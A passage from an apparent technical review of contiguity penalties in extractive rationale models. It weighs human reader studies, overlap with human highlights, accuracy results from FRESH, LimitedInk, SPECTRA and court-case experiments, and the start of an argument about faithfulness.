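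The gap in readability ratings between random blocks (3.49) and human highlights (4.16) was wider on MultiRC. But FRESH's contiguous rationales, at 3.68, were rated only a little more readable than random blocks.

The effect on accuracy is less certain. Accuracy rose in five of the six pairs, but most of the differences are small for 100 items. FRESH's gain on Movies, from 0.87 to 0.92, is a difference of five reviews, which could easily be chance. The only clear gain is for random text on Movies, from 0.65 to 0.84. A random block averages more than 200 words, and film reviewers rarely write that much without revealing their opinion.

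For Lei and colleagues' model on MultiRC, accuracy fell from 0.66 to 0.57 with contiguity. That is a difference of nine items, so it too could be chance. A plausible explanation is that MultiRC evidence spreads over several sentences, so a single block of about 60 words may hold only some of it. A person who always gave the more common label, which makes up 57% of the test set, would have done about as well as readers did with the contiguous version. The easier, contiguous text still made readers more confident (2.90 against 2.45), although their answers were no better and perhaps worse.

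Every contiguous rationale in this study was a single block, even those from Lei and colleagues' model. The study therefore measures the effect of unbroken text, and a contiguity penalty that leaves four or five spans would probably have a smaller effect.

### Choosing words when the shape is equal

Even random text becomes more useful when it is contiguous, so a fair test of whether a method picks good words has to hold the rationale's shape constant. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* with LimitedInk, a select-then-predict model that trains with a fused-lasso penalty and extracts a rationale of any requested length.

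The researchers took 100 reviews from the Movies test set and used LimitedInk to extract rationales covering 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each. They also built random rationales with the same number of words and with as many separate spans as LimitedInk produced on average, so that if the random text did worse, it would not be because it was more broken up.

Workers in the earlier study were asked to disregard any similar passage they had already read. To avoid this weakness, Shen and colleagues divided 200 qualified crowdworkers into ten groups so that nobody would see the same review twice. They also replaced the hidden words with ellipses of random length, which kept readers from working out how long the review was. The 110 people who took part completed 1,169 sets of five reviews.

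At 10% length, people guessed the sentiment correctly 61% of the time from LimitedInk's rationales and 63% of the time from random text. Each figure comes from about 585 judgements, so a two-point gap is well within chance. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference between LimitedInk and random text (p = 0.02), but their test compares how often people answered "positive" or "negative", not how often they were right. The results suggest that at this length, which is still more than 70 words for a typical Movies review, the model's choice of words gave readers no measurable help.

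Longer rationales did better. Shen and colleagues report an F1 score for each class. For negative reviews, it balances the share of a reader's "negative" answers that were right against the share of negative reviews that the reader caught. The score for positive reviews works the same way. LimitedInk scored higher than random text by 0.03 on both classes at 20% length and by 0.10 at 40%, where the scores were 0.80 against 0.70 for negative reviews and 0.81 against 0.71 for positive ones. People's accuracy with LimitedInk levelled off at around 40% of the review, while most earlier work on this dataset had extracted 10% to 30%.

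So a rationale that is long enough for a classifier can still be too short for a person. In one of the paper's examples, from a different dataset, the model correctly predicts a positive label from a short rationale built around "life-affirming", although the phrase does not reflect the writer's own sentiment. A contiguity penalty might add a few neighbouring words, but if the total length is fixed, the rationale must lose words from elsewhere in the text.

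Shen and colleagues did not show readers a version of LimitedInk trained without the contiguity penalty, so their study did not test whether the penalty itself helped. They also used only film reviews that the model had classified correctly, so readers could score well by understanding the review and ignoring the model.

The accuracy figures also can't be compared with those from the FRESH study, because that study took a majority vote. If three people are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority vote is right 78% of the time.

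### Why agreement with human highlights is a weak test

Reader studies are slow and expensive, so most papers report overlap with human highlights instead. The first section showed that a span-based score can rise from 0 to 1 when a method gathers the same number of correct words into one run. The usual word-level score, token F1, can rise too, for a different reason. It equals

2 · (words that both selected) / (words the method selected + words the annotator marked)

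Suppose an annotator marks one span of 30 words in a 100-word text. A method can select ten words and has found one useful word in the middle of that span, but it has no good basis for choosing the other nine. If it chooses them at random, about 2.6 of the nine will fall in the span on average, which gives an F1 of 0.18. If it chooses the nine words nearest the first, all ten fall in the span and F1 is 0.50.

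The method identified one useful word in both cases. The gain comes entirely from the annotator's habit of marking long passages, which makes the neighbours of a marked word likely to be marked too. If the annotator had marked 30 isolated words across the text, adding the neighbours would have left F1 at roughly 0.18. This kind of filling raises F1 especially when the labels are sentence-level, as in BeerAdvocate.

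How much text annotators highlight also varies within a single dataset. In the version of Movies that Jain and colleagues used, the training and tuning sets have sparse highlights and the test set has much fuller ones. A researcher who chooses a penalty weight by overlap on the tuning set is therefore matching short highlights, but the final score compares the model's rationales with highlights more than four times as long.

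LimitedInk's scores on Movies show that an overlap figure can mean little without a baseline. The model selected half of each review and found 50% of the words annotators had marked, which is what a random half would find. Its token F1 was 0.34, higher than the 0.24, 0.23 and 0.28 of the three earlier kinds of select-then-predict model in the same comparison. But if annotators mark 31% of the text, highlighting the entire review would give an F1 of about 0.47. Comparisons of overlap need at least a random baseline with the same length and number of spans, like the one Shen and colleagues built for their readers.

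The human highlights used as a reference are uncertain. *LiTEx* (2025) reports a check on 201 items from e-SNLI, a dataset in which people explained whether one sentence follows from another. Two annotators saw each item with its label and an explanation, and highlighted the words that supported the explanation. Their highlights overlapped with each other's at 0.889, where 1 means identical selections, but with the dataset's original highlights at only 0.659 and 0.712. These people agreed on the label and worked from the same explanation, so much of the disagreement was about which words to include. A method's overlap score could therefore change within that range because its spans became slightly longer or shorter, without its rationales becoming any better or worse.

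Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, raise the more basic objection that a rationale may differ from human highlights either because the explanation method is at fault or because the model is wrong or reasoned differently from people. If the difference comes from the model, a good explanation should differ from the annotators' highlights. Training a mask to look more like those highlights would hide the cases that a person checking the model most needs to see.

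### How a neighbour's highlight changes a word

Many explanations show the full text and colour each word according to its mask value, instead of hiding the unselected words. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found that how important a word seems to readers also depends on the colours of the words next to it.

The researchers showed people 150 sentences from Wikipedia, coloured to explain a model that supposedly separated facts from non-facts. For one word in each sentence, people rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought it was to the model. In one experiment, with 64 participants, the colours were random. In another, with 36, they came from SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among the input words. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to see how the neighbouring words' colours affected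 the ratings, after allowing for the word's own colour, its length and several other properties.

They treated two neighbours as a phrase if the words belonged together grammatically and also occurred together unusually often, as "New" and "York" do. With random colours, they found two opposite effects:

- Within a phrase, the word on the left pulled the rating towards its own colour, if the rated word was moderately coloured. A strongly coloured "New" would make "York" seem more important. Jacovi and colleagues call this assimilation.
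- Outside a phrase, neighbours on both sides pushed the rating away from their own colour. A word beside a strongly coloured but unrelated one seemed less important than its colour indicated. They call this contrast.

The results with SHAP colours were less tidy. The effect came from the right-hand neighbour within a phrase, with assimilation for weakly coloured words and contrast for moderately coloured ones. Jacovi and colleagues suspect that this happened because the SHAP values of adjacent words depend on one another. They present the study as proof that such effects exist in a common setting, and don't claim that the same pattern will appear everywhere. In the experiment with random colours, a word's own colour mattered far more than its neighbours' colours.

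None of the participants saw masks from a contiguity penalty, so any conclusion about smoothed masks is an inference. Suppose a soft mask gives "New" a value of 0.9 and "York" 0.5. Readers may already see "York" as more important than 0.5, because they read "New York" as a unit. A penalty that evens out the two values would then change the reader's impression less than it changes the numbers.

Giving neighbouring words the same colour works against the reader when a phrase boundary separates them. People seem to use differences in colour to tell unrelated words apart, and the fused lasso removes those differences without regard to grammar. In the earlier example, where the penalty produced "delicious. a very pleasant", equal colouring would lead a reader to think that the full stop, the article and both adjectives mattered equally. The reader cannot tell from the colours whether the model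 used the words between the adjectives, which is a question of faithfulness.

Contrast with a strongly coloured span could also make readers underestimate the value of a moderately important word just outside it, if that word isn't part of the same phrase. A total variation penalty preserves sharp edges, so it would keep this effect at the ends of a span while removing it inside. Hard masks are more difficult to judge, because they have only extreme values and Jacovi and colleagues found that extreme colours can suppress assimilation.

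Some of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants also marked down explanations with oddly placed highlights, such as one in the text "greedy algorithm. In this paper, we", which crosses a sentence boundary. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that explanations should respect syntax, which position-based penalties do not.

In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for a system that detects fake reviews, participants asked for highlighting that was more selective and less visually noisy, with notes on why particular words mattered. A contiguity penalty can't supply those notes. It reduces the number of fragments, but if it fills gaps it also highlights more words, which makes the highlighting less selective.

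### Predicting the model, including its mistakes

Researchers usually test whether an explanation helps someone understand a model by asking that person to predict what the model will do. The test is most informative when the model is wrong, because general knowledge then no longer leads to the right prediction.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni ran a test of this kind on product reviews and abstracts of scientific papers. People saw only the three strongest pieces of evidence for a prediction and had to guess the class. All the predictions had high model confidence, but half were wrong. A guess that matched the model's class earned 1 point if the person was confident and 0.5 if they were unsure, and a guess that did not match lost the same amount.

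Two of the methods, LRP and DeepLIFT, trace a model's output back through the network to the input words. The researchers used each of them to select either single words or phrases of two to four words, and did the same with random selection. These are the average scores on the texts that the model had misclassified:

| Method | Reviews, single words | Reviews, phrases | Abstracts, single words | Abstracts, phrases |
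|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| LRP | −0.01 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.04 | −0.01 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Phrases did better than words in five of the six pairs. But three phrases contain six to twelve words, so readers saw two to four times as much text. On the abstracts, random selection gained 0.21 from phrases and LRP gained 0.23, so nearly all of LRP's gain could have come from showing more text. When a good classifier confidently assigns an abstract to the wrong field, the abstract probably reads like that field, and a few random phrases may be enough to give that impression.

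The choice of words mattered more than whether they were contiguous. LIME, which showed only three single words, scored 0.64 on the misclassified texts in both datasets, higher than any score in the table.

In another task, people saw the highlights of two models that had predicted the same class and had to say which model was more reasonable. One model was much less accurate than the other. On the reviews, no method was significantly better than random highlighting. On the abstracts, highlighting phrases helped people identify the worse model when both models were right (LRP scored 0.24 for phrases and −0.01 for words), but not when both were wrong (−0.01 for phrases and −0.05 for words). People also tended to prefer whichever explanation showed more evidence, which would favour methods that highlight more text.

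*Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2020) tested how the shape of highlights affects people working with an unreliable model. The 480 participants read comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and estimated what share of people would find each one toxic, choosing among four ranges. The researchers picked comments so that the model would be wrong on about half. Participants saw each comment in full, and most groups also saw the model's prediction.

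Accuracy was 52.4% in the group that saw all the passages the model classified as toxic, 52.6% in the group that saw only the passage from which the model predicted best, and 51.8% in the group that saw isolated toxic keywords. People who saw the prediction without highlights were 52.5% accurate. None of the differences was significant, and the groups were large enough that a five-point effect would probably have been detected.

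This study comes closest to testing whether contiguity helps people catch errors, and it found no benefit, but it is not a clean test. The keywords came from a separate, simpler classifier, so they differed from the other highlights in more than contiguity. The model predicted "nontoxic" for about half of the comments, and on those all three versions highlighted little or nothing. Everyone could also read the full comment, so nobody depended on the highlights to understand it, whereas readers in the FRESH study did.

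The highlights did change which mistakes people made. Among people who saw no prediction, highlights raised the rate of missed toxicity from 27.6% to 35.3% and lowered the rate of false alarms from 17.9% to 13.3%. Carton and colleagues think that people concentrated on the highlighted text and overlooked toxic content elsewhere. A penalty that drops isolated pieces of evidence could make that problem worse by removing the only cue that would have sent the reader to another part of the text. Among people who saw a prediction, the full version of the highlights also cut the time per comment from 11.9 seconds to 10.0.

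*HoT* (2025) found a similar trade-off with a modern language model. It prompts the model to mark facts in the question and refer to them in its answer. When 63 students judged whether the answers were right, the highlights cut the time they needed by nearly 25%. The highlights also raised the students' accuracy on correct answers from 78.8% to 84.5%, but lowered it on incorrect ones, because the students became more inclined to accept answers. Readable spans may have the same drawback if they make highlights more persuasive, but the study did not vary the shape of the highlights.

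How a highlight looks can also be separated experimentally from whether it is right. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, asked 200 people to predict the decisions of a simulated AI that sorted curves into two classes. The class depended on whether a short stretch of the curve held a peak or a valley, and a smooth coloured band showed people where to look. For some groups the researchers moved the band partly off the true stretch, without changing its smoothness or its general appearance. People practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more:

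| Share of the band on the true stretch | Accuracy of people's predictions |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a band that was 30% off target was almost useless, although it looked just as clean. The difference between bands that were 100% and 85% on target was inconclusive, which leaves open whether people can tolerate small errors of position. People's ratings of the explanations tracked how accurately they predicted the AI only when the bands were fully correct. With worse explanations, people who felt they understood the AI were not reliably better at predicting it.

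This result is a stronger warning about readability ratings than the random blocks in the FRESH study, because here people had to predict the AI. However, they were looking at curves and had only the band to guide them, whereas someone reading a film review can notice that a highlighted passage is irrelevant.

Recent work shows that the right explanation can help people spot errors. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025), participants saw a prediction alongside similar examples. When the system chose the examples by the features that mattered to the classification, participants rated wrong predictions as less correct than they did with ordinary nearest neighbours (2.49 against 2.83), and their ratings of right predictions hardly changed. However, these explanations were whole examples rather than rationales, and none of these studies from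 2025 and 2026 compares how well people predict a text model's errors from contiguous and scattered rationales of equal length.

The nearest recent comparison uses a language model in place of human readers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) gave three small open-weight models a passage and a question, then had GPT-5-mini predict how each model would answer a second question about the same passage. They measured how much the predictions improved when GPT-5-mini also saw an explanation of the first answer. Explanations that named the most influential sentence raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 10 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model. Those that named the most influential word changed it by at most about one point in either direction, and those that named three words helped only slightly.

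A whole sentence gives far more information than one word, so this comparison again mixes contiguity with length. Hong and Roth did separate content from fluency by having another language model rewrite the selected evidence as a smooth explanation. These rewrites improved predictions by only about 2 points, much less than a plain template that quoted the sentence. As with the human ratings, text that read better was not more useful for predicting the model's behavior.

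Results from simulated readers may not carry over to people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models in this role can bypass the explanation. In a second test, Hong and Roth trained a small model to imitate each question-answering model, with and without its explanations. The gains from highlighted evidence in this test agreed only weakly with those measured using GPT-5-mini, and for some formats the two tests ranked the results in opposite orders.

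## What contiguity costs in predictive accuracy

A contiguity penalty can change accuracy only in a select-then-predict model, where it affects which words reach the predictor. The exchange argument doesn't cover imperfect searches or new texts, so we need experiments to find the size and even the direction of the effect.

A fair comparison keeps the number of selected words fixed, since length alone can change accuracy considerably. Guerreiro and Martins ran SPECTRA with selection limits from 2% to 20% of the text, using one random seed. On SST, whose sentences average 17 words, F1 rose from 0.73 at 5% to 0.80 at 10%, although the higher limit allows only about one more word per sentence. On the much longer IMDB reviews, F1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.90 at every limit.

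### One block against scattered words

FRESH gives the cleanest comparison because its two versions differ only in the shape of the selection, and each trains a new classifier on the text it selects. Jain and colleagues ran it on five datasets in 2020. One, Evidence Inference, contains abstracts of medical trials, and the task is to identify the reported relation between a treatment and its comparator. The table gives average F1 on the test set, with the lowest and highest scores across seeds in brackets. The percentages are the share of text kept.

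| Selection | SST (20%) | AGNews (20%) | Evidence Inference (10%) | Movies (30%) | MultiRC (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 0.90 (0.89–0.90) | 0.94 (0.94–0.94) | 0.73 (0.73–0.78) | 0.95 (0.93–0.97) | 0.68 (0.68–0.69) |
| FRESH, attention, contiguous | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.88 (0.88–0.89) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) | 0.93 (0.90–0.94) | 0.63 (0.60–0.62) |
| FRESH, attention, top-k | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) | 0.66 (0.64–0.70) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) | 0.63 (0.62–0.64) |
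| FRESH, gradient, contiguous | 0.70 (0.69–0.72) | 0.85 (0.84–0.85) | 0.67 (0.62–0.68) | 0.94 (0.92–0.95) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |
| FRESH, gradient, top-k | 0.68 (0.67–0.70) | 0.86 (0.85–0.86) | 0.62 (0.61–0.64) | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) | 0.66 (0.65–0.67) |
| Lei and colleagues' model, contiguous | 0.71 (0.49–0.83) | 0.87 (0.85–0.89) | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.83 (0.80–0.92) | 0.62 (0.62–0.64) |
| Lei and colleagues' model, top-k | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.47 (0.38–0.53) | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) |

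(The attention result for contiguous text on MultiRC contains a misprint, since an average of 0.63 cannot lie outside its own range.)

Jain and colleagues' figures for FRESH don't support their statement that top-k selection seems to do "a bit better" than contiguous selection. Contiguous selection scores higher in five of the ten comparisons, top-k scores higher in three, and two are ties. With attention scores, contiguous selection ranges from 0.03 worse on AGNews to 0.02 better on Evidence Inference, and the average difference is close to zero. With gradient scores, it does better on four of the five datasets.

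Most of these differences are also too small to mean much. The Movies test set has 199 reviews, so a difference of 0.01 is about two reviews. For FRESH, the ranges across seeds for contiguous and top-k rationales are clearly separate only on AGNews with attention scores. The test set there has 7,600 articles, and the gap of 0.03 is probably real. The choice of importance scores mattered far more than the shape of the rationale on SST, where attention beat gradients by 0.11 for contiguous text and 0.13 for top-k.

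The two datasets at the extremes suggest that contiguity lowers accuracy when the useful words are far apart. An AGNews article averages 30 words, so the model has to classify its topic from about six. A company's name at the start and a market term near the end may each be a strong clue, and one block of six words can't include both. In Evidence Inference, the supporting evidence is typically a snippet that reports the result, and 10% of an abstract is about 35 words, enough for a sentence or so. A block can include the whole statement, while top-k selection may keep the name of the treatment and omit the direction of its effect. Contiguous selection did better on this dataset with both kinds of FRESH score and with Lei and colleagues' model, though the seed ranges overlap in each comparison.

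On MultiRC, the model had little accuracy to lose from being limited to a single block. Its F1 is only 0.68 even with the full passage, so it was not using much of the evidence. A single block should do more harm to a model that does use the evidence, since it spreads over several sentences.

Contiguity may also help gradient scores by reducing noise. The contiguous rule adds up the scores in a run of words, so errors in individual scores partly cancel. If the errors are independent, the error in the average of six scores is about 40% as large as the error in one. Noisy scores would then gain more from the rule than accurate ones, which fits the results on SST. Nobody has tested this explanation, however.

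### A shape the predictor has not trained on

Top-k selection did beat contiguous selection on four of the five datasets for Lei and colleagues' model, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of contiguity. The model tended to select everything or nothing, so Jain and colleagues cut its rationales to the required length and shape only at test time, and its predictor had not trained on single blocks of that length.

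Guerreiro and Martins made the same test-time cut in 2021 on five datasets, with three ways of training the model. Top-k selection scored higher than a single contiguous block in all 15 comparisons. With plain REINFORCE, for example, top-k had an F1 of 0.84 on IMDB and 0.92 on AGNews, while a single block had 0.65 and 0.86. They conclude, as Jain and colleagues did, that contiguous selection trades accuracy for coherence.

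Contiguous rationales did worse in 19 of 20 comparisons when researchers imposed contiguity at test time, but in only three of ten when the classifier trained on contiguous text. Much of the apparent loss in accuracy therefore seems to come from the mismatch between training and test. Top-k selection keeps the words that the selector scored highest, which are also the words that the predictor saw most often in training. A contiguous block has to replace some of these with neighbours that the predictor rarely saw. The type of network alone doesn't explain the contrast, because Jain and colleagues used BERT for both Lei and colleagues' model and FRESH.

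They also tested HardKuma, and each shape did better on two of the four datasets. Those results are hard to use because the reported average for contiguous selection on AGNews is 0.77 with a range of 0.18 to 0.78, and those figures can't both be right for any small number of runs.

All of these experiments force the rationale into one block, which is a stricter condition than a penalty. At an exact optimum and equal length, the training loss with a penalty would lie between the loss with no contiguity constraint and the loss with a single block. The FRESH results suggest that even a single block reduces accuracy only slightly on most of these datasets, so a moderate penalty might reduce it even less. But they don't show how accuracy changes when the penalty acts during training and disturbs the search.

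### A penalty during training

Fusedmax and sparsemax make a closer test of the penalty itself, since they differ only in the total variation term. Guerreiro and Martins trained both as selectors:

| Dataset | Score, sparsemax | Score, fusedmax | Text kept, sparsemax | Text kept, fusedmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (F1) | 0.82 | 0.81 | 17% | 60% |
| AGNews (F1) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 13% | 32% |
| IMDB (F1) | 0.89 | 0.88 | 2% | 2% |
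| Hotel reviews (F1) | 0.89 | 0.85 | 3% | 4% |
| Beer reviews (squared error, lower is better) | 0.019 | 0.018 | 11% | 26% |

The lengths are similar only on IMDB and the hotel reviews, where scores were 0.01 and 0.04 lower with the contiguity term. Even the larger loss is uncertain, because scores ranged across seeds from 0.77 to 0.90 with fusedmax and from 0.87 to 0.92 with sparsemax. On SST and AGNews, fusedmax scored 0.01 lower even though it kept more than twice as much text on average, so the loss at equal length could be larger. Fusedmax may score lower because it gives neighbouring words equal weight, which gives the predictor less information about which of them the selector scored highest.

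### LimitedInk and a penalty that seemed to help

The opposite result comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one component of a system at a time. Shen and colleagues did this in 2022 with LimitedInk on the Movies dataset:

| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete model | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Without the contiguity penalty | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Without the length term | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
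| Without context-aware sampling | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Without the prediction loss | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.34 |

Removing the contiguity penalty lowered F1 by 0.09, so predictions were much better with the penalty in this case. There are at least three possible explanations.

One benefit of contiguity is less overfitting. A text of 30 words has 593,775 possible selections of six words, but only 25 of them are contiguous blocks. The Movies dataset has only 1,600 training reviews, so a selector free to choose any words can find some that happen to go with positive labels in those reviews but don't predict the label in others.

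Another possible reason is that there are fewer attractive masks to explore, so noisy training may be more likely to find a good one. A third is that the predictor starts from BERT, which learned from running text. BERT may therefore make better use of a phrase such as "not a good film", which resembles that text, than of "not" and "film" taken from different sentences.

Training scores would help distinguish these explanations. If the unpenalised model overfits, it should do better than the penalised model on the training reviews and worse on the test reviews. If its search failed, it should do worse on both. The published ablation gives only one set of scores for each version.

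There are also reasons to doubt that contiguity made the difference. All three versions that still had a prediction loss scored between 0.79 and 0.83, whichever component was missing. Removing the length term relaxes a restriction on the selector, and it is hard to see why this should lower the score by 11 points unless training went badly. The contiguity penalty was also tiny. In the published settings, each boundary added 0.00005 to the training objective. A mask that kept a random half of a 770-word review would have about 385 boundaries, which would add 0.019, whereas guessing between two classes gives a prediction loss of 0.69.

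Shen and colleagues don't report how much the ablation results vary across random seeds. A drop of 0.09 corresponds to about 18 of the 199 test reviews, which is more than one would expect from the choice of reviews alone. But in the FRESH experiments, Lei and colleagues' model varied from 0.80 to 0.92 on the same dataset when only the seed changed. If Shen and colleagues ran each ablated version once, an unlucky seed could account for the whole difference.

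The gain also didn't recur on the same reviews with FRESH, which is easier to train. There the contiguous version was 0.01 better with gradient scores and 0.01 worse with attention scores. If a BERT classifier could predict much more accurately from phrases than from scattered words, FRESH should have improved too. The penalty most likely made LimitedInk easier to train, if it helped at all.

### Court cases and paragraphs

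Contiguity makes less sense when the units are already complete passages. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) studied 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Each case lists its facts chronologically in numbered paragraphs, about 25 on average. The model predicts which articles of the human rights convention the applicant says the state violated, and selects paragraphs to support its answer. A beating during an arrest and a doctor's report months later may both support an allegation of torture but be separated by a dozen irrelevant paragraphs.

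Chalkidis and colleagues expected that the contiguity penalty would not help. They tested three weights for it, with a target rationale length of 30% of the paragraphs, and compared the selected paragraphs with those the judges cited in their decisions. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five runs on the development data.

| Contiguity weight | Classification F1 | Paragraphs kept | Precision against the judges' citations |
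|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.2 ± 0.5 | 31.7% ± 1.1 | 39.0 ± 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 73.2 ± 0.8 | 31.3% ± 2.5 | 34.1 ± 6.3 |
| 0.1 | 72.8 ± 0.5 | 49.4% ± 20.6 | 23.9 ± 1.6 |

They dropped the penalty from their later experiments. A weight of 0.1 clearly damaged the rationales, making them longer, much less predictable in length, and less like the judges' citations. At 0.01, the drop in precision is within the spread between runs.

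The growth in length is roughly what the gap rule predicts. The sparsity term also had a weight of 0.1, and both terms are averages over the case. In a case of 25 paragraphs, once the rationale is at its target length, filling a gap adds 0.004 to the penalty for each paragraph and subtracts 0.0083 by removing two boundaries, so filling gaps of one or two paragraphs lowers the combined penalty. If 30% of the paragraphs were scattered at random, filling all gaps of that size would raise the share to about 45%. The large standard deviation suggests that individual runs were less regular than this, and some may have kept nearly every paragraph.

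The first column of scores shows almost no loss of accuracy from contiguity, but those scores probably come from the full text. If so, the experiment did not measure how well the model predicts from contiguous paragraphs. On the test data, the model without a contiguity penalty scored 73.1 when it read every paragraph and 69.5 when it read only the selected ones, and the development score of 73.2 is much closer to the first figure. Even 69.5 may overstate how well the model predicts from the selected paragraphs alone. The network mixes information between paragraphs before it selects any, so a selected paragraph can carry traces of the ones left out, as Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge.

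### Sensitivity to the penalty weights

A badly chosen weight can cost more accuracy than contiguity does. Jain and colleagues' search over 20 combinations for Lei and colleagues' model, which often ended in a full or an empty rationale, shows how easily this happens. They minimised

prediction loss + λ₁ · max(0, share kept − d) + λ₂ · (boundaries) / (L − 1)

where d is the target share and L is the number of words. They drew λ₁ between 0.01 and 1 and chose λ₂ from 0, 0.5, 1 and 2.

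If d = 20%, keeping the full text adds 0.8 · λ₁ to the objective. At λ₁ = 0.01 this is 0.008, so leaving text out barely lowers the objective. At λ₁ = 1 it is 0.8, which is more than the 0.69 by which a perfect prediction can lower the loss compared with guessing between two classes, so even an empty rationale scores better than the full text. Both kinds of failure were therefore optimal or nearly optimal somewhere in the search range.

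Because this version averages over the boundaries between words, one span in the middle of a 17-word SST sentence adds 0.125 · λ₂, while the same span in a 770-word film review adds 0.0026 · λ₂. Jain and colleagues had to repeat the search even when they changed only the target length. Their search included λ₂ = 0, but they plotted the results against rationale length, not λ₂, so the plots don't show how the contiguity term affected accuracy.

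Letting training adjust the sparsity weight, as HardKuma does, has not removed the problem. Jain and colleagues ran HardKuma with the settings from its published code and got an F1 of about 0.60 on SST. Guerreiro and Martins tuned it carefully and got 0.80 with a smaller network. They also differed from Jain and colleagues in using HardKuma's own rule for the final selection, which they found critical to its performance.

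Stronger penalties do not reliably give tighter control over how much text is selected. When Chalkidis and colleagues raised the weight of their sparsity term from 0.1 to 0.5, the share of paragraphs selected rose from 31.7% to 37.6%, further from the 30% target, and classification F1 fell from 73.2 to 71.3.

Ruggeri and Signorelli try to avoid the balancing act. A weighted sum cannot tell a model with a prediction loss of 0 and a mask penalty of 1 from a model with 0.5 of each. Their method first requires the prediction loss to be below a tolerance, and then scores candidates by

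√((1 − mask penalty) · (1 − prediction loss))

This gives 0 to the first model and 0.5 to the second, so a good prediction can't make up for a useless mask. But the tolerance is another setting to choose. It was 0.1 for the random strings and 0.6 for a dataset of hate speech.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers on text mostly adopt the contiguity term as standard. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) presents compactness and coherence terms as the usual way to make rationales intelligible to people. Tran and colleagues leave the weight of their continuity loss to be tuned. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* uses a different smoothness term, which pulls the width of each word's influence towards 3, and gives it a fixed weight of 0.02.

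In the 2025 revision of their paper, Ruggeri and Signorelli change the weight between datasets to match the shape of the human highlights. For the models they compare with their own, they set it to 0 on the hate speech data, where combining several annotators' highlights by majority vote had left mostly fragments. They don't report how a different weight would have affected accuracy. The 2021 court-case experiment, which tried three weights, still seems to be the clearest published test of that effect on text.

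In *Are Compact Rationales Free?*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2026) train a selector to pick small tiles from microscope images of tissue, while the classifier stays frozen. Their contiguity term is the average squared distance of the selected tiles from their common centre. They report that training is less stable without this term. They describe it as an aid to optimisation and do not imply that diagnostic tissue lies in one place. This supports the idea that a contiguity term can help the search, as it may have done in LimitedInk.

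They also fed the frozen classifier only 32 tiles per slide and measured AUC (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance). On lung cancer slides, AUC was 0.954 with their selected tiles and 0.969 with randomly chosen ones. The selected tiles did slightly better on breast slides (0.885 against 0.881) and prostate slides (0.945 against 0.931). Random tiles come from all over the slide, which may help when the evidence is widespread, but they also differ from the selected tiles in ways other than spread.

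When Jung and colleagues trained the classifier together with the selector, its validation AUC fell by more than 15 points within two epochs. But a few months earlier, three of the same researchers had reported success with joint training in *ReaMIL* (Jung, Choi and Kim, 2026). Their model selected small, spatially compact sets of tiles, and its AUC matched or slightly exceeded that of the ordinary classifier. Joint training began only after a warm-up period, so whether compact evidence reduces accuracy at all may depend on the training schedule.

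## What contiguity costs in faithfulness to the model

A contiguity penalty can make a rationale misleading without changing accuracy, by highlighting words the model didn't use and leaving out words it did. The usual faithfulness scores measure this problem only roughly, because they depend on the rationale's shape as well as its content.

### The argument that smoothing distorts

The case against smoothing rests on four premises:

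1. A model can base its prediction on words that are far apart.
2. The contiguity penalty depends only on the mask, so two models that use different words incur the same penalty for the same mask.
3. When the penalty changes the best mask, it therefore does so by adding words the model ignored or by dropping isolated words it used.
4. Readers assume that the model used the highlighted words and didn't use the others.

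*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) supports the first premise by noting that transformers such as BERT and GPT compute the relations between all words in parallel, so a word can interact directly with a distant one. The paper gives an example from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from the other. The prediction depends on combining "available" in one sentence with "has a" in the other. An explanation made of unbroken spans can't show this combination until a span covers nearly all of the text. *PE* (2024), a later method for grouping words, allows gaps for the same reason. But this only shows that transformers can combine distant words, and a particular model may still rely on neighbouring words in a particular text.

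The second premise follows from the penalty's formula. The third roughly follows from the exchange argument if the search is exact, because a stronger contiguity penalty then can't improve the rest of the objective. Real searches are less reliable. A mask found without a penalty may already misrepresent the model, like the one with artefacts in the sky, and smoothing can then remove errors as well as add them.

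Whether the fourth premise holds depends on how the reader interprets a span. A cautious reader might take a span to mean only that the evidence is somewhere inside it. Including words the model ignored would then make the explanation less precise, but not false. Leaving out a word the model used is an error either way, because the reader will look for the evidence in the wrong place.

### A distant negation and a phrase with filler

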